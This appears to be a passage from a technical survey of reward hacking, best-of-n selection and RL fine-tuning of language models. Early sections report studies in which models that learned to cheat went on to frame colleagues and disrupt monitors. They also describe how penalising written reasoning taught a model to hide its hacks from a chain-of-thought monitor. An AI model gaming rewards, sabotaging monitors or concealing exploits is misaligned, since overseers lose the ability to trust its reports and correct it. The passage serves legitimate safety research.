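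Anthropic's model and training environments are private, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports results for two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models. In one group of runs, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three exploits. Before RL, these models used the exploits very rarely, and models without that training never did. During RL, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for the runs in which the model learned to cheat.

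| Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 65 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 39 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 25 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The damage appeared mostly in one or two tests. Golechha and colleagues also ran the same RL with the exploits disabled. Compared with that baseline, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo was clearly more misaligned overall. The increase was less certain for the smaller model, because its baseline had also become slightly more misaligned.

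Training on the documents alone, without RL, made two of the four models more misaligned, which Anthropic had not seen. In another group of runs, which combined the documents with prompts describing the exploits, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. The tests may understate misalignment, since telling one of the cheating models that it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. That check covered only two models and used small samples.

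Exploits can also spread when a model is trained on selected answers. After researchers repeatedly fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own best-of-n answers to four sets of exploitable tasks, reward hacking was 2.6 times as common in their tests of generalisation.

None of these experiments includes best-of-n without training. Gao and colleagues used both methods against the same reward models, but they didn't test whether exploits spread to unrelated tasks. A direct comparison would run selection and RL on the same vulnerable coding problems and then give both systems the tests in the table. The selection system's generator would behave exactly as before if selection were switched off for those tests; otherwise, the result would depend on which answers scored highest.

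Recent commercial models may have less of this problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal an exploit. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes using GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more advanced model during its training on coding tasks. This monitor was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

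Developers might then want to penalise reasoning that mentions an exploit. Intelligibberish's *Punish an AI for Cheating and It Learns to Hide* (2026) summarises OpenAI's attempt to do this, in which the model stopped writing openly about hacking but still hacked at a significant rate.

Google accidentally did something similar when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run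 without this pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A team that counted only mentioned hacks would have measured a 10% drop, even though the total rose by 26%.

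Using the monitor only for selection avoids training the model to stop mentioning its exploits, but it can still select exploits that go unmentioned. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are exploits and 11.2% of those are unmentioned. Discarding every answer that mentions an exploit cuts the share of exploits from 20% to 2.7%, all of them unmentioned. If the system draws 16 answers, filters them this way and then ranks the rest with a scorer that rates exploits above other answers, it returns an unmentioned exploit 30% of the time. Without the filter, it would return an exploit 97% of the time.

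The monitor is still a useful measure as long as the team applies it to all the candidates, not only the returned answers. The next batch will still include mentions of 88.8% of its exploits, because filtering doesn't change the generator's weights.

Reasoning can also become less informative when no penalty targets its content. Golechha and colleagues found that with a KL penalty of 0.02, Olmo models more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. Without the penalty, the reasoning was more explicit about the cheating. The effect persisted in later runs with several random seeds, possibly because the penalty applies to every token, so a model incurs a smaller penalty if it keeps its usual reasoning and changes only the few tokens of the exploit. A KL penalty may therefore make exploits harder to spot even while it limits drift.

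### Safeguards during training

The most reliable fix is to remove the exploit from the environment. Wu and Tang note that denying a model write access to its tests is simpler than their own method of discouraging it from using that access. The model should also be able to solve the tasks it is given, since both of their models returned to cheating sooner when reward for honest solutions was scarce.

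Adding checks doesn't always help if the reward itself is flawed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The table shows how often a much larger model classed a two-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking.

| Training reward | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
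|---|---|---|
| Structure of the answer only, favouring refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Keywords from the reference answer added | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Keyword check of visual evidence also added | 27.7% | 36.7% |

The third reward gave credit for naming things in the image, and models could get it without using the image properly. On a separate chart task, using a language model to judge whether the evidence was real reduced hacking. Larger models hacked less under the first reward, but even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were worse than those from before RL.

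The choice of algorithm affects how strongly an extreme reward changes the model. Yao and colleagues also tried a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards. If one answer in a group of eight uses the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO.

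To detect hacking that RL has created, Yao and colleagues look at the answers whose proxy score is higher than it was for the model before RL. If hacking is more common among these answers than overall, they conclude that training is creating new failures. But hacking can be more common among higher-scoring answers without any training. In the four-answer example, the exploit makes up 1% of draws from the reference model, but 3.7% of second draws that outscore the first. A team using this measure should therefore compare its result with the same calculation on two sets of answers from the reference model.

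New comparisons on the current model's answers can correct a reward model, and they are most useful partway through an exploit's spread. To learn that the exploit is bad, the reward model needs pairs in which only one answer uses it. When 0.1% of answers contain the exploit, 10,000 random pairs include about 20 such pairs. At 50% there are about 5,000, and at 99% only about 200. A team that waits until nearly every answer contains the exploit will have to include answers from an earlier checkpoint.

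Stopping early helps only if the team can tell when cheating begins. In Wu and Tang's runs, a team checking between steps 10 and 25 would have seen the exploit disappear, shortly before it came back in a form that worked. Golechha and colleagues saw some longer runs learn to cheat, collapse to almost no reward and then learn to cheat again more consistently. A decline in cheating is therefore not enough evidence that a run is safe to continue.

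A monitor can also be used before answers affect the weights, either to penalise the ones it flags or to remove them from the batch. *Steering RL Training* compares these two approaches. The table below gives the GRPO advantages for a group of eight answers: one exploit that the monitor flags, one that it misses, one honest solution and five failures. Passing answers get a reward of 1 and failures get 0.

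| Safeguard | Flagged exploit | Missed exploit | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Remove the flagged answer | none | +1.58 | +1.58 |
| Give the flagged answer a reward of −1 | −1.88 | +1.46 | +1.46 |

Both safeguards increase the push towards the exploit that the monitor missed. If it keeps missing the same kind, training will favour that kind.

Wu and Tang's method uses the model's internal activations to monitor for shortcuts. They took 60 pairs of sentences in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other didn't, and used the average difference in activations as a "shortcut" direction. Answers that rewrote the tests scored much higher along this direction than other answers. One version of the method subtracts 2 from the reward for each standard deviation by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds the group average.

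Suppose every exploit in a group of eight answers has the same high shortcut score, and every other answer has the same low one. If only one answer is an exploit, its reward falls from 3.5 to −1.8. If four are exploits, each still gets 1.5, more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. This version therefore works best while exploits are rare. A second version multiplies the reward, and at the published setting it removes at least the whole reward from every answer whose shortcut score is above the group average, including honest ones. Wu and Tang report that changing the training signal suppressed hacking more reliably than altering activations while the model wrote. Training against these scores could still make them less informative, as happened with Google's written reasoning.

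For this reason, at least one monitor should stay out of training. The team can use it to decide when to stop a run or what to repair, but shouldn't turn its output into a reward. Choosing among many checkpoints by its score also optimises against it, though far less than thousands of gradient updates would.

Some safeguards aim to keep an exploit from spreading to other behaviour, rather than to prevent the exploit itself. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate the exploit with breaking rules. Anthropic's researchers reported clearer results with this method than Golechha and colleagues, who tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model. Olmo learned to cheat under all six, and fastest when the prompt encouraged it. It framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often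 with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect.

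## How to combine selection and training

A team can use one reward signal for both selection and training. It can train a model on the answers that selection returned, select among the answers of an RL-trained model, or train a model for the selection step that will follow. Combining the methods can improve results, but it can also optimize a flawed score further than either method would alone.

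### Fine-tuning on selected answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the cost of selection from every query into training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe it in three steps:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt.
2. Score the answers and keep only those with the highest score. With a verifier, these are usually the correct ones.
3. Fine-tune the model to make the kept answers more likely, as in supervised training on human-written examples.

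If the team keeps only the best answer for each prompt, this training ideally reproduces the best-of-n distribution. If it keeps every correct answer, prompts count in proportion to how often the model solves them, so a problem with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with 10%. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), 34 of the 100 training problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. Capping the number of answers kept per prompt or drawing more samples for hard prompts would even this out. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) adjusts the sampling budget during training.

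The team can then sample from the new model and repeat the procedure. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-n sampling from a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² sampling from the original model. Three rounds of four answers each can therefore reach best-of-64 with only twelve answers per prompt. In the four-answer example, the third round would undo most of the gain in true quality.

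In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a web-browsing agent with a single round of rejection sampling. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,300 recorded browsing sessions, then sampled four answers per question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each of these, they trained on the correct answer with the most reasoning steps. This favours thoroughness, but it may also teach the agent to take unnecessary steps. They also mixed in some of the earlier data so that the model wouldn't forget the answer format. The agent beat Search-R1, an RL-trained search agent, by around 20% on questions that need several searches. But the two agents used different tools and training data, so the result doesn't show that rejection sampling is better than RL.

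### What the discarded answers are worth

Fine-tuning on correct answers adds the gradient of ln π for each correct answer and nothing for the wrong ones. This is the policy gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and no baseline. If every update uses fresh samples, discarding the wrong answers doesn't change the average direction of the update.

Rejection sampling and GRPO treat easy problems differently. Suppose a model always solves a problem and uses two methods equally often, but in one group of eight answers, five happen to use the first method and three the second. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero, while rejection sampling trains on all of them and shifts the model towards the first method. That method is then more likely to outnumber the other in the next group too.

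This may explain a pattern in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy faster than GRPO at first, but entropy fell quickly and GRPO later overtook it, though the final differences were small. The table shows average accuracy in percent on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
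| Rejection sampling, repeated | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Rejection sampling with probability ratios and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Policy gradient, skipping prompts with all-correct or all-wrong answers | 56.4 | 28.5 |

According to the researchers, GRPO beats a plain policy gradient mostly because it ignores prompts where every answer is wrong. Dividing by the spread of the rewards made little difference.

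Chaudhry found a much larger gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and problems whose answer is a count or another whole number computed from a range of integers. In the main comparison, both methods used the same 73 training problems, each of which the untrained model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. Chaudhry tuned the settings for rejection sampling but not for GRPO.

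| Training method | All test problems | Out of every 100 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 29 |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% | 23 to 30 across three training sets |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% | not given |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 53 |

Three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between one round and GRPO. That gain is uncertain because running the same evaluation on a different machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points.

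Much of the difference between the studies may come from how often each method resampled. Xiong and colleagues sampled new answers in every iteration and drew prompts from about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's single-round version trained for several passes on answers the untrained model had written, while GRPO drew new samples at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry also kept every correct answer, so easy problems dominated the training data. A team that wants to avoid RL should therefore resample often and balance its prompts before concluding that it needs to train on wrong answers too.

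### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, trains on the worst of n answers as well as the best. Let F(y) again be the share of the reference distribution that scores no higher than y. Under best-of-n, an answer's log-probability changes by (n − 1) ln F(y) plus a constant. The average of ln F is −1/n for the best of n answers and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. Training should therefore raise the log-odds between them by an average of

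$$(n-1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8, the target is 18.2. One part of the BoNBoN loss penalises the squared difference between this target and the actual change. The other part makes the best answer more likely, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

Neither part worked well alone. Imitating the best answers used the data inefficiently and improved the model only slightly. Training on pairs sets only the ratio between two probabilities, so the model could lower both as long as it lowered the worse answer's probability more. The lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Using both parts, Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to a win rate of about 85% in dialogue, with little change in answer length. The highest possible win rate for best-of-8 is 88.9%. They used a reward model as the true measure of quality throughout, so this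 result shows that the model learned to imitate selection but not that people preferred its answers.

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two KL divergences between the model and the best-of-n distribution. Reducing the forward divergence means imitating selected answers. Reducing the reverse divergence is a form of RL whose reward is ln F(y), apart from a small correction for repeated answers. On a summarisation task, weighting the two divergences equally reduced both, while using either alone mainly reduced one.

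Estimating F(y) takes many samples, so Sessa and colleagues' practical version, J-BOND, aims at best-of-2 from a moving reference model called the anchor. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw two answers from the anchor and train the model to imitate the better one.
2. Draw one answer from the model. Give it a reward of −ln 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise.
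3. Update the model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the anchor, then move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the model's, for example 2%.

The constant in the second step makes the average reward match ln F(y) for a typical answer. An answer in the middle of the anchor's ranking loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

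On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, did with any of four KL penalties. J-BOND's reward kept rising as the anchor moved, so developers don't have to choose a final divergence in advance. They still have to decide when to stop training, because the measured reward was only a proxy.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeating best-of-n without mixing in the reference model eventually puts all the probability on the top-scoring answers, which in the four-answer example means the exploit. Mixing in the reference model at every round gives a less extreme limit. The paper's method, WIND, approximates this limit by looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for a KL penalty. Each round needs only two answers per prompt and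 a judgement of which is better.

After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, WIND scored 77.2% on GSM8K and the researchers' own variant of J-BOND scored 76.1%, a difference no larger than the sampling error on a test of about 1,300 problems. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, WIND scored 8.20 and the J-BOND variant 7.78. WIND also ran faster.

### Whether the scorer's errors carry over

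A model that perfectly imitates best-of-n also imitates its mistakes. In the four-answer example, a perfect copy of best-of-64 would return the exploit 47% of the time, and turning selection off would no longer prevent this. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that BOND is more robust to reward exploitation than ordinary RL because it uses ranks instead of raw scores, but they don't test this. One round of best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, but with a moving anchor this limit grows with every round.

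Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the divergence between WIND's ideal policy and the trained one. More training rounds and samples shrink every term in this bound except 2δ/β, where δ is the judge's largest error in predicting which of two answers wins. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this term is 1 nat.

Verifiers can also let errors through, since a correct final answer may follow from faulty reasoning. Similarly, if an RL-trained teacher's answers contain exploits that the filter misses, the student model learns them as good examples.

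Distillation lets the team check the selected answers with a held-out scorer and remove any that exploit the reward signal before the model trains on them. The team has to repeat this check in every round of distillation, because the new model may exploit the signal in ways the old one never did.

### Combinations in published models

For several years, developers have used selected answers in training large models. Sessa and colleagues cite Llama 2, from 2023, as an example of fine-tuning on best-of-n answers. They also report that J-BOND was used to train Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1, two families of open-weight models from 2024.

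DeepSeek used rejection sampling between RL stages to train DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025. It sampled answers from an RL-trained checkpoint, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model on these and other data before running RL again. With this order, RL can find better solutions before the developers filter out badly written ones. DeepSeek-V4's 2026 recipe, described earlier, also distils RL-trained models.

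### Selecting from an RL-trained model

Selecting again with the score used in training may add little, as WebGPT's combined system showed. If RL has already brought a model to the best-of-64 distribution, picking the best of four of its answers is equivalent to picking the best of 256 from the untrained model. This raises the highest possible win rate against the untrained model only from 98.5% to 99.6%, and it further favors any remaining answers that exploit flaws in the score.

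A scorer with different errors can add much more. The table is for a model that has reached the tilted distribution for the four-answer example at β = 0.5. The system then picks the best of four answers sampled from it.

| How the system picks an answer | Probability of the exploit | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Best of 4 by the training score | 0.81 | −0.44 |
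| Best of 4 by a scorer with no errors | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| Random choice after removing exploits | 0.01 | 1.52 |

The check in the last row detects the exploit but can't rank the other answers. Selecting with it still more than doubles quality, so a second scorer can help without being better overall than the first. It mainly has to catch the errors that training has made common.

In Bhatnagar's image experiment, a picker unrelated to the training reward raised the RL model's accuracy by nearly ten points. For language models, pass@k shows how much a perfect verifier could add. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reports that after ordinary RL, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.2% on MATH with one answer and 56.8% with the best of 16. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the figures were 22.2% and 42.6%. The possible gain from selection was more than three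 times as large for Gemma.

In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO-trained models were correct in 70% to 77% of single samples. On a subset of 100 problems, at least one of 64 samples was correct for about 96% of the problems. The untrained model did as well on that subset, at 98%, although only 42.5% of its single samples were correct. With a perfect verifier and 64 attempts, RL would add nothing on these problems, but it can reduce the number of attempts needed. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 40% to 75%, reaching a 95% chance of a correct answer takes three attempts instead of six.

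These figures assume a perfect verifier, so a team should first test the scorers it actually has on the RL-trained model's answers.

### Training for the selection step

Ordinary RL rewards a model for the average quality of its answers. If a system will always draw n answers and return one, the model needs only one good answer in the batch, provided that the scorer can find it. Inference-aware fine-tuning therefore trains the model on the result of the whole procedure. With a perfect verifier, that result is pass@k, whose derivative with respect to a problem's success rate p is

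$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

When a model gets k attempts at a problem, the weight that training gives to an improvement on that problem reflects the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains. If another attempt succeeds, a better answer makes no difference.

At k = 8, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 has a weight of 8 × 0.9⁷ = 3.83, and one with a success rate of 0.6 has a weight of 8 × 0.4⁷ = 0.013, so the harder problem counts about 290 times as much. Improving the success rate by one percentage point adds 3.7 points to pass@8 on the harder problem and about 0.01 on the easier one. Ordinary RL gives every problem a weight of 1, so pass@8 training puts extra weight on problems the model solves less than about 26% of the time.

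The weight multiplies the ordinary gradient, which becomes very small when correct answers are rare, so it doesn't make impossible problems learnable. If training adjusts the raw score of correct answers directly, the weighted gradient is proportional to kp(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). At k = 8, this means the gradient is largest for problems that the model solves about one time in nine.

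Walder and Karkhanis estimate the pass@k gradient from n sampled answers by changing the answers' rewards. A correct answer gets k/n, and a wrong one gets k/n multiplied by the chance that k − 1 of the other answers, picked at random, include a correct one. For n = 8 and k = 4, the gap between the two rewards is 0.29 when one of the eight answers is correct and 0.14 when two are. When six are correct, the gap is zero because any four answers must include a correct one.

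The table shows their results on MATH, in percent. As in the derivation, the scores for more than one attempt assume a perfect verifier.

| Model | Trained for | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |

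Training for k = 8 added about five points at 16 attempts but lowered single-answer accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This loss matters if the system sometimes has time for only one answer, or if its verifier doesn't work on some questions.

Training for pass@k can lower average pass@1, even though raising the success rate on any one problem raises both measures for that problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that all prompts share the same weights, so an update that helps with one problem can harm another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 10% to 12% but lowers it on an easier one from 60% to 55%. Average pass@1 falls from 35% to 33.5%, so ordinary RL would reject the update, but average pass@8 rises from 78.4% to 81.9%, so pass@8 training would favour it.

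One remedy is to change k during training. Walder and Karkhanis report that this improved both single-answer accuracy and pass@k. A run could start with a large k to work on hard problems and finish with k = 1 to make each answer more reliable.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that KL-regularised pass@k training has the same optimum as ordinary RL with a different KL penalty for each prompt:

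$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Here p* is the success rate at the optimum, which can be calculated from the reference model's success rate. At k = 8 and β = 0.1, the optimum raises a 10% success rate to about 42% and a 60% rate to about 62%. With the same β, the optimum for ordinary RL would be nearly 100% on both. Pass@8 training gains little from raising the rate on the harder problem above 42%, because at least one of eight attempts already succeeds 99% of the time.

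KAPPO, a method from Matrenok and colleagues, estimates each prompt's success rate once before training and then adjusts the penalty or rewards. An existing RL algorithm can then optimise pass@k without drawing k answers to every prompt at each step. They report that training on single answers matched a method that used several, with a fraction of the compute. KAPPO's formula assumes that the optimiser can set each prompt's success rate separately, so it doesn't rule out the interference that Barakat and colleagues describe.

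When the verifier available at query time is imperfect, training can use a more accurate reward. Chow and colleagues use the imperfect verifier to pick the best of n answers during training, then reward the model according to the true quality of the chosen answer. This can teach the model to avoid wrong answers that the verifier tends to score highly. They also developed a supervised version that learns from expert answers.

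Their methods raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%, and its pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. When at least one of the 32 candidates was correct, the verifier picked a correct one about 45% of the time before training and about 46% after, so most of the improvement came from better candidates. The verifier missed an available correct answer on 33% of all problems before training and 36% after, so a better verifier could have added far more than the four points gained from training.
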